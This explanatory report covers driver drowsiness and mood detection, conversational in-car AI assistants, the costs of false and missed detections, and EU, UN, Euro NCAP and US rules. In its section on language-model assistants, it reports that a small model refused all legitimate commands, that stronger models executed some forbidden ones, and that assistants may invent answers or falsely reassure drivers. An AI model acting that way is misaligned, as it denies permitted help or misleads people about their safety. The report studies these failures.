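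In a study by Bond and colleagues, forty people drove a motion-based simulator three times, once in silence, once with a scripted voice and once with a ChatGPT-based assistant that they could start talking to whenever they liked. Their acceleration, sideways movement and lane position varied 15–22% less with the assistant than in silence, although the researchers had expected that conversation might distract drivers.

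Steadier driving isn't necessarily safer, though. Drivers doing a mental task often keep their lane more steadily but notice hazards later, and Bond and colleagues did not measure reaction times. Participants also chose when to talk, so they could stay quiet in difficult moments. An assistant that starts talking because it has detected drowsiness takes that choice away. The researchers also didn't try to make anyone drowsy or angry, and the assistant had no measurable effect on negative mood.

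### Can conversation keep a drowsy driver awake?

The closest test of this idea, *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025), put 40 people in a Renault that drove itself around a closed track at up to 50 km/h, with a safety driver beside them. After about half an hour of videos and requests to take control, the participants sat through seven dull three-minute laps. On the sixth lap, an assistant built on GPT-4 talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation.

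Sleepiness had risen in both groups beforehand. It then fell among those who talked to the assistant, and they rated themselves significantly less sleepy than the others. They also fidgeted less and looked around more, although some kept yawning and blinking slowly.

The participants were not very sleepy before the conversation. Their average rating on the Karolinska scale was 4.3, on the alert side of the middle and far below the EU's warning level of 8. They drove in daylight, and the researchers excluded people with a history of fatigue or sleep problems. Participants knew the study was about a conversational assistant, which may have influenced their ratings. Because the comparison group sat in silence, a chime or a song might have worked just as well. Seeing Machines co-funded the research, and two of the researchers worked there.

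The benefit may also have been brief. The second rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, and Cockram and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts. One participant suggested two or three minutes of conversation every 20 minutes. On a three-hour drive, that would mean about nine conversations, and the assistant might become less stimulating or more irritating each time. Other participants already found it boring, and some said they would turn off an assistant that kept raising subjects they didn't care about.

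Cockram and colleagues also describe earlier simulator tests that used repeated conversation. In one, a recorded voice spoke to people every three minutes during a 30-minute automated drive. They felt less sleepy than people without the voice and had no microsleeps, which are brief, involuntary lapses into sleep. In a follow-up, people who heard the voice were 39% more likely to take control of the car successfully. This suggests that the benefit goes beyond feeling more awake, at least while the voice keeps talking.

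Conversation may also help in ordinary driving. Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spoken task late in an 80- to 90-minute drive improved lane keeping, though the drivers still reported feeling less engaged by the end.

The benefits of caffeine and naps last longer than any these experiments have shown for conversation. Coffee usually takes about half an hour to work and can then help for several hours. A nap of 15 or 20 minutes provides some actual sleep, though people may feel groggy briefly after waking. Drivers can combine the two by drinking the coffee first and napping while it takes effect, but neither replaces a night's sleep.

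Conversation may be enough for a driver who is only bored, but in one who has slept only four hours, it may hide sleepiness without reducing it. That driver could feel alert enough to keep driving, then fall asleep once the conversation stops. A car that can't distinguish boredom from sleep loss would do better to suggest a rest stop first and use conversation to help the driver get there.

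## What can go wrong when a car or AI assistant acts on the inference?

The harm from a wrong estimate depends on what the car does with it. If software wrongly classifies an alert driver as sleepy, recording that in a log may never matter, but forcing the car to stop on a motorway can kill someone. The table lists eight actions, roughly from least to most harmful when wrong, with a hypothetical example of each kind of error.

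| Action | False detection (driver is alert) | Missed detection (driver is drowsy) |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | A haulage company takes a rested driver off the rota | After a crash, the log suggests that the driver was awake |
| Change music or climate | Cold air and loud music annoy the driver | The cabin stays warm and quiet |
| Suggest a rest | The driver loses 15 minutes | The driver passes the last rest area for 50 km |
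| Start a conversation | The voice distracts the driver at a junction | A bored driver gets sleepier |
| Brake earlier in an emergency | The car brakes while the driver is already steering around an obstacle, and the car behind hits it | Braking starts at its usual, later time |
| Limit speed | The driver can't finish overtaking a lorry | The car leaves the road at full speed |
| Refuse to start | A parent can't drive a sick child to hospital | An exhausted driver sets off |
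| Make a controlled stop | A lorry hits the stationary car | The driver falls asleep and drifts into oncoming traffic |

Logging an inference doesn't affect the drive, but an error in the log can surface weeks later, when nobody can check it. Refusing to start is usually less dangerous than making a controlled stop because the car is already stationary. NHTSA makes a similar distinction for alcohol, saying that preventing the car from moving is likely to be effective but that intervening once it is moving is harder. A check at the start would miss many cases of drowsiness because people often get sleepy later in the trip.

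The harm from a missed detection depends on what other protection remains. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 110 km/h while approaching a stationary car, and emergency braking slows the driver's car at 8 m/s². If a drowsiness estimate makes braking start 60 metres away, the driver's car stops in time. If the system misses the drowsiness, ordinary emergency braking still starts half a second later, at 45 metres, and the driver's car hits the stationary car at 53 km/h.

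### How sure does the car need to be?

Rearranging the earlier comparison of costs and benefits for alarms gives a rule for any of these actions. If p is the probability that the driver is drowsy, and B and C are again the benefit of a correct action and the cost of a mistaken one, the car should act when:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

With C = 1 and B = 20, a chime is justified when the probability is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. With C = 400 and B = 100, a forced stop is justified only above 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. The values of C and B are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and do not come from crash data.

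The rule compares one action with doing nothing, but a car can choose among several actions. The next table shows the average value of each action, p × B − (1 − p) × C, for the same illustrative numbers.

| Probability that the driver is drowsy | Chime | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 | −385 |
| 15% | 2.2 | −325 |
| 50% | 9.5 | −150 |
| 82% | 16.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 75 |

If the inference has an 82% chance of being right, a forced stop is better than doing nothing but worse than a chime. It becomes better than a chime only above 83%. A heart-based detector could rarely justify a forced stop by itself, since even the optimistic detector in the earlier threshold table was right only 77% of the time at its strictest setting.

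The rule also needs a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which half the windows were drowsy, and it gives a new window a score of 0.85. If only 1% of everyday windows are drowsy, the same evidence implies:

odds = (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.057, or a probability of about 5%

That is barely enough for a chime. An engineer who took the 0.85 at face value would let the car force a stop.

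### When acting changes the evidence

A car that acts on its estimate of the driver's state can change the signals it measures. Suppose a driver's heart rate falls to 66 beats a minute and the drowsiness detector sounds a chime, which startles the driver and raises the rate to 80. A separate stress detector registers the jump, so the car dims the lights and plays slow music. The heart rate falls again, which sets off another chime. The cycle can repeat even though both programs are working as designed. It is foreseeable in any car that combines the two functions, though this example is not a documented incident.

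The opposite error is to assume that a driver who has been briefly startled into alertness has recovered. Tesla's owner's manual page *Driver Drowsiness Warning* describes an alert that clears once the driving patterns that indicate drowsiness stop. But a startled driver may steer carefully for several minutes and still be just as short of sleep. The car could instead keep a record of the warning for the rest of the trip and require less evidence before issuing another.

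Talking alters HRV, so a car that starts a conversation with a sleepy driver can't easily use HRV to check whether the conversation is helping. Warnings can also corrupt the data that engineers use to improve the detector. If a correct warning makes a driver sit up and steer well, an automatic review of the next few minutes may label the warning a false alarm.

Two estimates can conflict. The earlier example detector has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so flagging a driver multiplies the odds of drowsiness by 0.85 ÷ 0.05 = 17, and not flagging one multiplies them by 0.15 ÷ 0.95 = 0.16. If a heart detector with this accuracy flags the driver and an equally accurate, independent steering detector doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of only 2.7. Starting from 1%, the probability of drowsiness rises to 2.6%, which is too low to justify the example chime. Starting from 10%, as might be reasonable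 at 4 a.m., it rises to 23%, which is high enough. A fixed rule such as "trust the heart sensor" would give the same answer in both cases.

Conflicts between different states are harder to resolve because the states can require opposite responses. A calming programme might help a stressed driver but send a drowsy one to sleep. If the car can't tell which state the driver is in, suggesting a break is safer than trying to raise or lower their arousal.

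Sensors also drop out, for example when a watch strap slips. Software that keeps using the last good reading will go on treating the driver as alert, while an alarm at every gap will quickly become unbearable. A small "monitoring unavailable" light avoids both problems and stops drivers from assuming that no alarm means they are fit to drive.

Even when every sensor works, the lack of a warning may be weak evidence that the driver isn't drowsy. If a driver has a 10% chance of being drowsy, that chance falls to 1.7% when the example detector gives no warning. The 2021 road experiment with consumer chest bands implied a sensitivity of only about 26% at the same specificity, and with a detector like that the chance falls only to 8%. A driver who relied on it to decide whether to keep going would know little more than one with no monitor, but would probably be more confident.

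### Assistants built on language models

Engineers can check every sentence of a conventional warning before the car goes on sale. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its sentences during the drive. It can fit them to the situation, but it can also leave out how uncertain the estimate is. An alarm that is right 15% of the time might support "You could be getting tired", but an assistant that receives only the label "drowsy" may tell the driver "You're falling asleep". Another foreseeable error, and a more dangerous one, is to tell a driver who asks "Am I safe to drive?" that everything is fine because no alarm has sounded.

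*Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) tested how errors in the estimate affect the message. The system combined labels for the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's emotion and behaviour into a risk score, and five language models wrote warnings for 213 scenes from a video dataset. When Inoshita deliberately supplied the wrong emotion, the tone or risk level changed in 52% of GPT-5-mini's messages. Mistaking weariness for anger, for example, can turn advice to rest into advice to calm down. This sensitivity is partly due to the system's design, which gave emotion the largest weight in the risk score.

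Another problem is that the score multiplies the danger of each label by the detector's confidence in it, so a 50% chance that the driver is dozing off counts the same as definite evidence of something half as dangerous. The first case calls for a quick check on the driver, but the second may need only a mild reminder.

Fixed templates received the highest overall rating, 0.795 out of 1, against 0.790 for the best language model and 0.653 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini lost points mainly because its messages were 12 to 14 words long, about twice as long as the smaller models' messages. The best language-model messages fit the situation better than the templates. But language models did much of the rating, and no drivers heard the messages, so we can't tell from the study which ones would make anyone safer.

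Timing is another risk. In the track test by Cockram and colleagues, the assistant started talking at a fixed place on the circuit, not in response to an estimate of the driver's state. It had instructions to pause if the participant seemed busy, but one participant still reached for the steering wheel when the voice began, mistaking it for a request to take control. Some people who were already alert found the conversation distracting. On a public road, an assistant that reacted to a drop in heart rate could start talking just as the driver reached a junction, unless it also used the map, speed and steering to decide when to speak.

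Bond and colleagues let the driver start the conversation, which avoids unwanted interruptions, but an assistant can still give bad advice when asked. Drivers asked theirs for guidance 19 times, and one asked whether it was all right to overtake the vehicle ahead, which an assistant can't judge if it can't see the oncoming lane.

An assistant that uses heart data might also give bad medical advice. If the sensor misses a beat, a steady pulse can look irregular, and the assistant might tell someone driving at 110 km/h that they could have a heart-rhythm disorder. It might also attribute real chest pain to stress from heavy traffic, or mistake fear for anger and tell a frightened driver to let go of their anger. Designers could prevent many of these foreseeable errors by withholding raw heart data from the language model and giving it a short list of approved responses.

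An assistant that controls parts of the car can take a wrong action as well as say the wrong thing. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 202 written scenarios, each with a spoken command, the speaker's role, the state of the car and the available tools. The models had to choose whether to carry out the command, refuse, ask for clarification or confirmation, leave the action to the driver, start an emergency response, or report that the necessary tool was missing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made the right choice 89% of the time.

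The three strongest models wrongly carried out the command straight away in two or three of the 161 scenarios where they should not have. They also recognised only 65% to 85% of the cases where the driver should do something by hand, such as switching off lane assistance at highway speed. When given general advice to be careful, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, stopped carrying out forbidden commands but also refused all 41 legitimate ones.

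In every scenario, the car had transcribed the command correctly and knew who was speaking. None required the models to act on an uncertain estimate of drowsiness or anger. That would probably be harder, because the assistant would have no request to check its action against.

Other tests measure whether an assistant admits what it can't do. *TRACE* (2026) uses CAR-bench, a simulated in-car setting with 58 tools and 19 rules. Some tasks remove a tool or its result, and the assistant has to say so instead of inventing an answer. An assistant would face the same problem if a heart sensor dropped out.

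### What carmakers have deployed

Most deployed functions that use heart data do little harm when the inference is wrong. Mercedes-Benz, for example, offers a "coach" that recommends combinations of lighting, seat massage and air conditioning based on traffic, weather and trip length. It can also use data from a Garmin watch. According to The CEO Magazine, this data includes the watch's stress estimate, which can draw on heart rate variability. The driver chooses whether to start the programme, so a wrong estimate usually leads to nothing worse than an unwanted suggestion.

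Mercedes has also announced an assistant that acts with less prompting. Good Morning America reported in 2024 that the assistant might cut a conversation short or start a seat massage if the driver's voice or driving style suggested stress. Ending a conversation is unusually safe because it removes a demand on the driver even if the stress estimate is wrong.

General-purpose language models have reached far more cars, but the driver mostly has to activate them. S&P Global reported that General Motors was bringing Google's Gemini to about 4 million vehicles in the United States. Google says drivers start it with a spoken phrase, a tap on the screen or a button on the steering wheel. *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (Walford, 2026) reports that GM confirmed in August 2026 that its own assistant would join Gemini later in the year. S&P Global describes that assistant as tuned with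 GM's vehicle data, which would make it technically easier to respond to how someone drives, though this isn't evidence that GM plans to infer drowsiness or mood.

Suppliers are promoting more active assistants. For the CES technology show in January 2026, Smart Eye (2025) prepared a demonstration that used a driver-monitoring camera to choose quiet moments for jokes and games and to lift the driver's mood. It was a concept that drivers could not yet buy. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026), experts said this kind of personalisation was raising questions about how much data cars collect.

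The most worrying deployed response is a Tesla message that involves neither a heart sensor nor a language model. A September 2025 update included the message "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused", according to MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025). Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it. Experts warned that drivers could use it unsafely.

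Switching on self-driving may keep a briefly distracted driver from drifting out of the lane, but having only to supervise the car may make a sleepy driver sleepier, as in the earlier experiments. The version of Tesla's manual on its Chinese site also says that the drowsiness warning works only when self-driving is off. On a car with those settings, accepting the suggestion to switch on self-driving would disable this warning just after the car had detected a possible sign of drowsiness, although other attention checks might remain.

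There is little public evidence of how often any of these products is wrong about a driver. Most published tests of language-model assistants use research prototypes, simulated users or written scenarios.

### A monitor that can withhold its answer

Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, built a monitor that can abstain when the classification is uncertain. A small classifier uses a short video of the driver, heart rate and skin conductance to label the demand on the driver "low" or "high" in only 3 milliseconds.

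A second program, called a gate, then estimates how reliable that answer is. It uses the classifier's confidence, the gap between the two labels' scores, how clean the body signals are, and whether a video-only classifier gives a different answer. If the reliability is too low, the gate can abstain and trigger a warning, or it can query a slower vision-language model, which interprets images and text. It can then use the slower model's answer, or accept the original answer only if the two match.

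The gate does not switch on an additional sensor. It sent 4% of samples to the slower model in one of the four runs and none in the other three. This low use was sensible because the slower model was less accurate than guessing and took 8.6 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 263 metres.

The team tested the system on manD, a public dataset of drivers in different scenarios. The averages over the four runs were:

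| | Small classifier alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that receive an answer | 100% | 84% |
| High-demand samples accepted as "low" | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| High-demand samples on which the gate abstains | 0% | 12.7% |
| High-demand samples missed or withheld | 17.4% | 18.0% |

The gate greatly reduced the most dangerous error, in which the system accepts a high-demand sample as "low". It did better than abstaining equally often at random, which would have left 14.7% of high-demand samples accepted as "low", and better than using the classifier's confidence alone, which would have left 10.3%. But the share of high-demand samples that the system failed to label correctly stayed about the same, so the benefit depends on what happens after the gate abstains.

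The system warns the driver whenever the gate abstains, which happens often when demand is low. In the first run, the gate abstained on about 187 of 466 low-demand samples (40%), as calculated from the published percentages. The classifier alone had wrongly labelled only three low-demand samples "high". This problem is easy to miss in the overall results because 89% of the test samples were high-demand. On an ordinary drive with mostly low demand and one decision a minute, a 40% abstention rate would mean about 24 unnecessary warnings an hour.

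The study is also weak evidence for heart-based monitoring. Its labels describe the demand each scenario was meant to create, and a program that knew only the scenario did almost exactly as well as the classifier. In a test with a stronger version of the classifier, replacing each driver's heart and skin data with another sample's made hardly any difference. Blanking those data cut the share of high-demand samples it missed from 15.2% to 8.4%, which should not happen if the classifier makes good use of the sensors, though false "high" labels also rose from about 0.4% to 4%.

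Qiu and colleagues also tried to predict when the classifier was about to make a mistake. Their forecast assumes that the system's action doesn't change the driver's state over the next few moments. They had no data on how drivers respond to a warning, so they assumed no effect rather than inventing one, but this leaves out the feedback between action and measurement. The forecasts made the gate somewhat safer on average but slightly worse on the most difficult combinations of driver and scenario. A threshold that suits most drivers can therefore fail for one person in one kind of situation.

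### Other safeguards

A graded response lets the car collect better evidence before it does anything drastic. Suppose an alarm means a 15% chance that the driver is asleep or close to it. The car prompts the driver to press a button, and 2% of alert drivers fail to respond within ten seconds, compared with 60% of dangerously sleepy ones (these rates are invented too). A missing response multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 84%, just above the illustrative level for a controlled stop. However, a car at 110 km/h travels 306 metres in ten seconds, so it can't wait for a response if it has already left its lane.

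Asking the driver to confirm works better for milder actions, such as adding a rest stop to the route. It stops the car from acting on a harmless change in heart rate. But a sleepy driver may wrongly reject the suggestion, so rejecting it should not silence every later warning.

Restricting what the software can reach limits the damage from a bad decision. An assistant that needs only speed and engine data should not be able to send commands to the brakes or steering. Making access read-only takes careful design even on the OBD-II port, because the port also accepts a command to erase stored fault codes. A separate gateway can pass a fixed list of harmless requests and block everything else.

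For assistants that do need to control something, Afroze and colleagues recommend an independent layer that checks permissions and the state of the car before any function runs. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes such a system for CAR-bench, in which the language model proposes an action and ordinary code makes the decisive checks. This code can reliably enforce a rule like "never start a conversation within 200 metres of a junction", but a permitted action can still rest on a false estimate because the code can't tell whether the driver is really drowsy.

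Carmakers also need to look for harm that can occur without a fault. The standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a failed sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a function has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Suppose a driver takes a beta blocker and has a heart rate of 52. The sensor measures it correctly and the software runs as written, but the classifier wrongly labels the driver drowsy. The car could then stop on a motorway and endanger people even though no component has failed.

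Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer would identify the dangerous stop as a hazard and the medication as a condition that can trigger it. It could then change the design, for example by preventing the car from stopping based on heart data alone, and test the new version with people who take beta blockers. It would also look for unknown triggers, both before and after the car went on sale. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as setting off exhausted because the car has a drowsiness alarm.

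The standard does not set a universal limit on mistaken stops, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one. To be 95% confident that mistaken stops occur less than once per million hours, for example, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of driving without one. That would take a thousand test cars, each driving eight hours a day, just over a year, and a substantial change to the classifier could mean repeating the test.

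## What do safety and data rules require?

EU law requires new vehicles to have a drowsiness warning, but a carmaker can pass the test with ten participants. Showing that a dangerous mistake is rare takes millions of hours of driving.

The European Commission's drowsiness regulation has applied since July 2022 and covers cars, vans, buses and lorries that can exceed 70 km/h. Drowsiness warnings have been mandatory in new vehicles sold in the EU since July 2024, according to *Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, an article from ALFIE, an EU-funded project on ethical AI.

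The system has to work by day and night, at speeds between 65 and 130 km/h, at least on divided multi-lane roads with visible markings. The Commission concentrated on such roads because drowsiness mostly occurs on long drives at a steady speed. In towns, drivers change speed and direction so often that drowsiness is hard to assess with current technology. Drivers may be able to silence the warnings, but they cannot turn off the monitoring, and the warnings come back on when they next start the car. If the system fails, the car has to show a constant visual signal.

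A warning may also get stronger until the driver acknowledges it, and better driving counts as acknowledgement under the regulation. The warning could therefore end while the driver is still short of sleep, as Tesla's alert could.

### How a carmaker passes the test

No machine can imitate the way a sleepy person drives, so the carmaker runs a trial with people, on the road or in a simulator. Participants rate their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale about every five minutes. The regulation recommends muting the alarm during the trial, because the sound could wake participants up before their next rating. An outside testing body then reviews the results.

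The system has to warn drivers at level 8 or above, and may do so at level 7. In the trial, a warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or just after it is at least 7. If the system gives no warning, the result depends on what the participant reports next:

| Successive ratings | Warning? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | Yes | False positive |
| 6, 7 | Yes | Correct warning |
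| 7, 8, 8 | No | Missed detection |
| 7, 8, 7 | No | Correct silence, recorded as an outlier |
| 7, 8, 6 | No | Test excluded as unreliable |

Rating sleepiness may itself affect the results. SAFER's *New partner project on sleepiness and driver monitoring* (2025) describes research at VTI, the Swedish road research institute, into whether rating their own sleepiness makes drivers temporarily more alert. If it does, a participant who reaches 8 without a warning might become more alert and report 7 five minutes later, and the missed detection would then be counted as a correct decision not to warn.

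The carmaker calculates sensitivity for each participant separately and then averages the results. The system passes if it meets either of these conditions:

- The average sensitivity is above 40%, or at least 35% on an open road.
- The lower end of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road.

The trial needs at least ten participants who did not help develop the system, and each must have at least one correct warning or missed detection. If each of ten participants gets sleepy once, the system passes by warning at least five of them in a simulator or four on an open road. Such a small trial measures sensitivity poorly. A system that detects only 30% of drowsy episodes in the long run would still have about a 35% chance of warning at least four of the ten, enough to pass on an open road.

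The Commission wanted a realistic target because the technology was immature and drowsiness affects people differently. It preferred the second condition, which it says ensures that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. But a carmaker can choose the first condition, which a system can meet even if it never warns half of the participants.

### No limit on false alarms

The regulation defines a false positive as a prediction of drowsiness when the driver isn't drowsy, but neither condition for passing uses the number of false positives. The carmaker can also leave out participants who never get sleepy, in which case their false alarms would not affect the score.

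Even a chime that sounds at random could reach the required sensitivity. Suppose it has a 10% chance of sounding in each five-minute interval. A participant gives a rating of 6, then five ratings of 7, then an 8. A chime in any of the six intervals between those ratings would count as correct, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

This is above the 40% threshold, even though the chime uses no information about the driver and would disturb an alert driver every 50 minutes on average.

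A carmaker should not be able to get approval for such a device, because it must also show how the behaviour that triggers the warning relates to drowsy driving. The regulation requires the design to "avoid or minimise the system error rate under real driving conditions". This covers false alarms but sets no figure for the testing body to check. The EU's separate rule on distraction warnings, in a Council of the EU text, is a little more specific because it identifies false positives as the error to minimise.

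The testing body also tests the warning, using a procedure the carmaker proposes. The car passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the testers may repeat a failed attempt twice. The test confirms that the alarm can sound, but not that it stays quiet when the driver is alert.

### Where heart data fits in

The regulation requires a drowsiness system to analyse data from the vehicle, preferably steering or lane position. Carmakers may add secondary measures, including physiological ones, to make it more reliable. A heart sensor could therefore support a steering-based system but not replace it.

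However, the system must work in normal operation "without the use of biometric information, including facial recognition". Whether this excludes heart data depends on the meaning of "biometric", which the regulation does not define. The EU's general data protection law limits the term to data that allow or confirm the identification of a person. Under that definition, a pulse reading used only to help estimate drowsiness is not biometric, though it may still be health data, which has special protection. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the term more broadly and does not require that the data identify anyone. Heart data would probably be biometric under that definition, and the regulation would then seem to forbid heart data here while allowing it elsewhere.

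The two provisions are compatible if the system must work without heart data but may use it when available. A cautious carmaker would therefore make sure its system passes the trial with the heart sensor switched off. This also makes practical sense, since drivers will sometimes leave their watches at home.

Personal calibration is also difficult because the system has to identify the driver before it can compare their heart rate with their normal rate. The regulation does not allow the system to rely on facial recognition for this, although drivers could select a profile themselves. The system may also continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, so storing weeks of heart-rate data is harder to justify if the system has to work without it.

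Even the authority that approves the car may not learn whether the car uses heart data, because the carmaker gives its list of secondary measures to the testing body, which does not pass it on.

### The UN regulation

Other countries have adopted the EU's approach. India's standard, ARAI's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning Systems* (2023), keeps the 40% sensitivity and the general clause on errors. It calls this a "learning curve" and allows for stricter requirements later. For buses and heavier lorries, it lowers the activation speed to 60 km/h because transport vehicles in India are mostly limited to 80 km/h.

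In March 2026, the UN forum that writes common vehicle rules adopted Regulation 182 on drowsiness warnings by 35 votes to none. *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, a page on the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs, describes the proposal as based on the EU regulation. New regulations from that session were expected to take effect on 20 October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026). Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals, so passing its test in one country can count in many others.

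The drafting group received evidence on both kinds of error. In June 2025, Loughborough submitted "Fatigue detection sensitivity and specificity", which GlobalAutoRegs lists under the companion regulation on distraction warnings. VTI submitted a paper on how to evaluate drowsiness systems. But Australia, which presented the group's progress reports, had said in April that the requirements should align with the EU's.

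The UN regulation probably sets no limit on false alarms, unless the drafters added one. The summary of the adopted proposal does not mention a limit, and the EU text on which the proposal is based has none. The drafters were already considering changes before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* includes an Australian paper from October 2025 on "opportunities for improvement" in the next version.

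A separate proposal would require crash recorders to store whether the drowsiness warning was on, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Investigators could use this data to see how often drivers had turned the warning off before a crash, but not whether the warning was accurate when it was on.

### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP is an independent organisation that rates the safety of new cars. Its tests are not a legal condition for selling a car, but carmakers want good ratings. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which it updated in July, offers up to 25 points for driver monitoring:

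| Driver's state | Points |
|---|---|
| Distraction, including phone use | 15 |
| Drowsiness | 2 |
| Impairment from other causes, such as alcohol | 2 |
| Microsleep (eyes closed for 1–2 seconds) | 2 |
| Sleep (eyes closed for at least 3 seconds) | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | 2 |

The protocol does not test whether a car recognises aggression, anger or any other mood. It requires monitoring to keep working while the driver talks, which would be difficult for a system that relied on HRV, because talking changes breathing, which affects HRV.

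To earn points for drowsiness, a car has to detect it by the time the driver goes above level 7 on the Karolinska scale, or the equivalent on another measure. The system must work from 50 km/h, a lower speed than EU law requires. A warning earns half a point. It must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, or the navigation system can suggest rest areas instead.

The other one and a half points are for making the car's safety systems more sensitive. The collision warning, the automatic emergency braking or both must respond at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver. The car must also help to keep the driver in the lane. At 110 km/h, a car travels 6 metres in 200 milliseconds. If braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car just short of an obstacle, braking 200 milliseconds later would mean hitting it at about 36 km/h.

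Euro NCAP explicitly allows for false detections. The car may return to its normal settings once it determines that the driver is no longer impaired, and the carmaker must provide convincing evidence of how it does this. For drowsiness, only cars that also detect microsleeps and sleep may do this. Other cars must stay in the more sensitive mode until the trip ends. Drivers can't restore the normal settings themselves, so a mistaken estimate may keep an alert driver's car in the more sensitive mode for hours. But letting drivers override the estimate would also let sleepy drivers reject a correct one.

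Euro NCAP tests closed-eye detection much more strictly than drowsiness detection. In its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver closes their eyes for up to 4 seconds to check whether the system detects microsleep, and for up to 7 seconds to check whether it detects sleep. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the carmaker's documents, though it may investigate further.

Testers also drive every car on public roads and record irrelevant warnings, such as a drowsiness alert when they feel wide awake. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points for a feature that drivers are likely to find seriously annoying. This gives carmakers a reason to reduce false alarms, but a short drive would miss many of them. If errors were random, a detector that classified the driver every five minutes with 99% specificity would give at least one false alarm on only 21% of two-hour drives.

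### The American law and the "kill switch"

The United States does not require drowsiness warnings. The closest provision is section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021. It directs the government to require technology in new passenger cars that does at least one of two things:

- It monitors the driver's performance and accurately identifies whether the driver may be impaired.
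- It accurately detects a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit.

Both options require technology that works passively (the driver does not have to blow into a tube, for example) and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The first option does not mention alcohol and could arguably include drowsiness, but NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress is almost entirely about drunk driving.

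NHTSA missed the 15 November 2024 deadline for a final rule. It reports that it has found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Its other main concern is that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions of errors a year.

NHTSA also lacks a suitable test for systems that detect impaired drivers. Federal law requires a test objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it would need other tools to test systems that infer impairment from a driver's face or behaviour. It also has to decide what a moving car should do after detecting impairment.

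NHTSA is holding back a rule partly because of false detections, while the EU already requires drowsiness warnings without limiting false ones. The difference is partly reasonable because a false warning usually does less harm than wrongly preventing a car from moving, but that does not justify setting no limit on false warnings.

NHTSA's report gives no date for a rule. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would move the deadline to 15 November 2027, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*. That later article reported that there was still no final rule. Attempts in Congress to repeal the section were pending, according to CarPro's *The Truth About the Proposed Vehicle Kill Switch*. Safety ratings could influence carmakers before the law does. NHTSA notes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to include features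 that counter risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, in the criteria for its top award by 2030.

Section 24220 does not put a government "kill switch" in 2027 cars, despite social media posts claiming that it does. Consumer Reports explains that 2027 models will have no mandatory technology for detecting intoxication and that no government-controlled switch exists. The law describes technology that makes its decision inside the car, and it does not require remote access for police or officials. But a warning alone would not comply. The car would have to be able to stop or restrict an impaired driver, so a mistake could also stop or restrict a sober one.

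### Fatigue and emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble counts anger and sadness as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, so systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents are not covered. A haulage company can therefore use a drowsiness detector without the safety exception, although data protection and employment laws still apply.

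A bus company that used heart data to detect angry drivers would need that exception. It would have a stronger case if the system only delayed radio messages than if managers used the results in performance reviews. Even then, a detector that can't reliably distinguish anger from fear or the effects of a hot cabin would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

Stress is less clear, because the word can refer to an emotion or a physical state. A system that reports only "high arousal" might avoid the ban, but a regulator could decide that it still infers emotions.

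The ban covers workplaces and schools, so it does not stop private motorists from using a mood detector in their own cars. The Act still treats other uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, and organisations that use it generally have to inform the people concerned.

### Driving data and insurance

Inferences about a driver can also cause harm after the trip. Consumer Reports says that carmakers have collected and sold driving data without customers' knowledge or permission, and that some drivers' insurance premiums rose as a result. Opting out can be difficult and may disable features such as roadside assistance or automatic crash detection, even if the driver has paid for them.

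In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced action against General Motors and its OnStar service over collecting and selling precise location and driving data without drivers' informed consent. The data included hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The resulting order became final a year later. It bars the company for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies, which insurers use to assess customers.

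The case shows why telemetry errors matter, although it did not involve heart data. An insurer could hold an unavoidable hard stop against a driver. A record of suspected drowsiness could be even more misleading, because the driver would have no hard stop to remember and explain.

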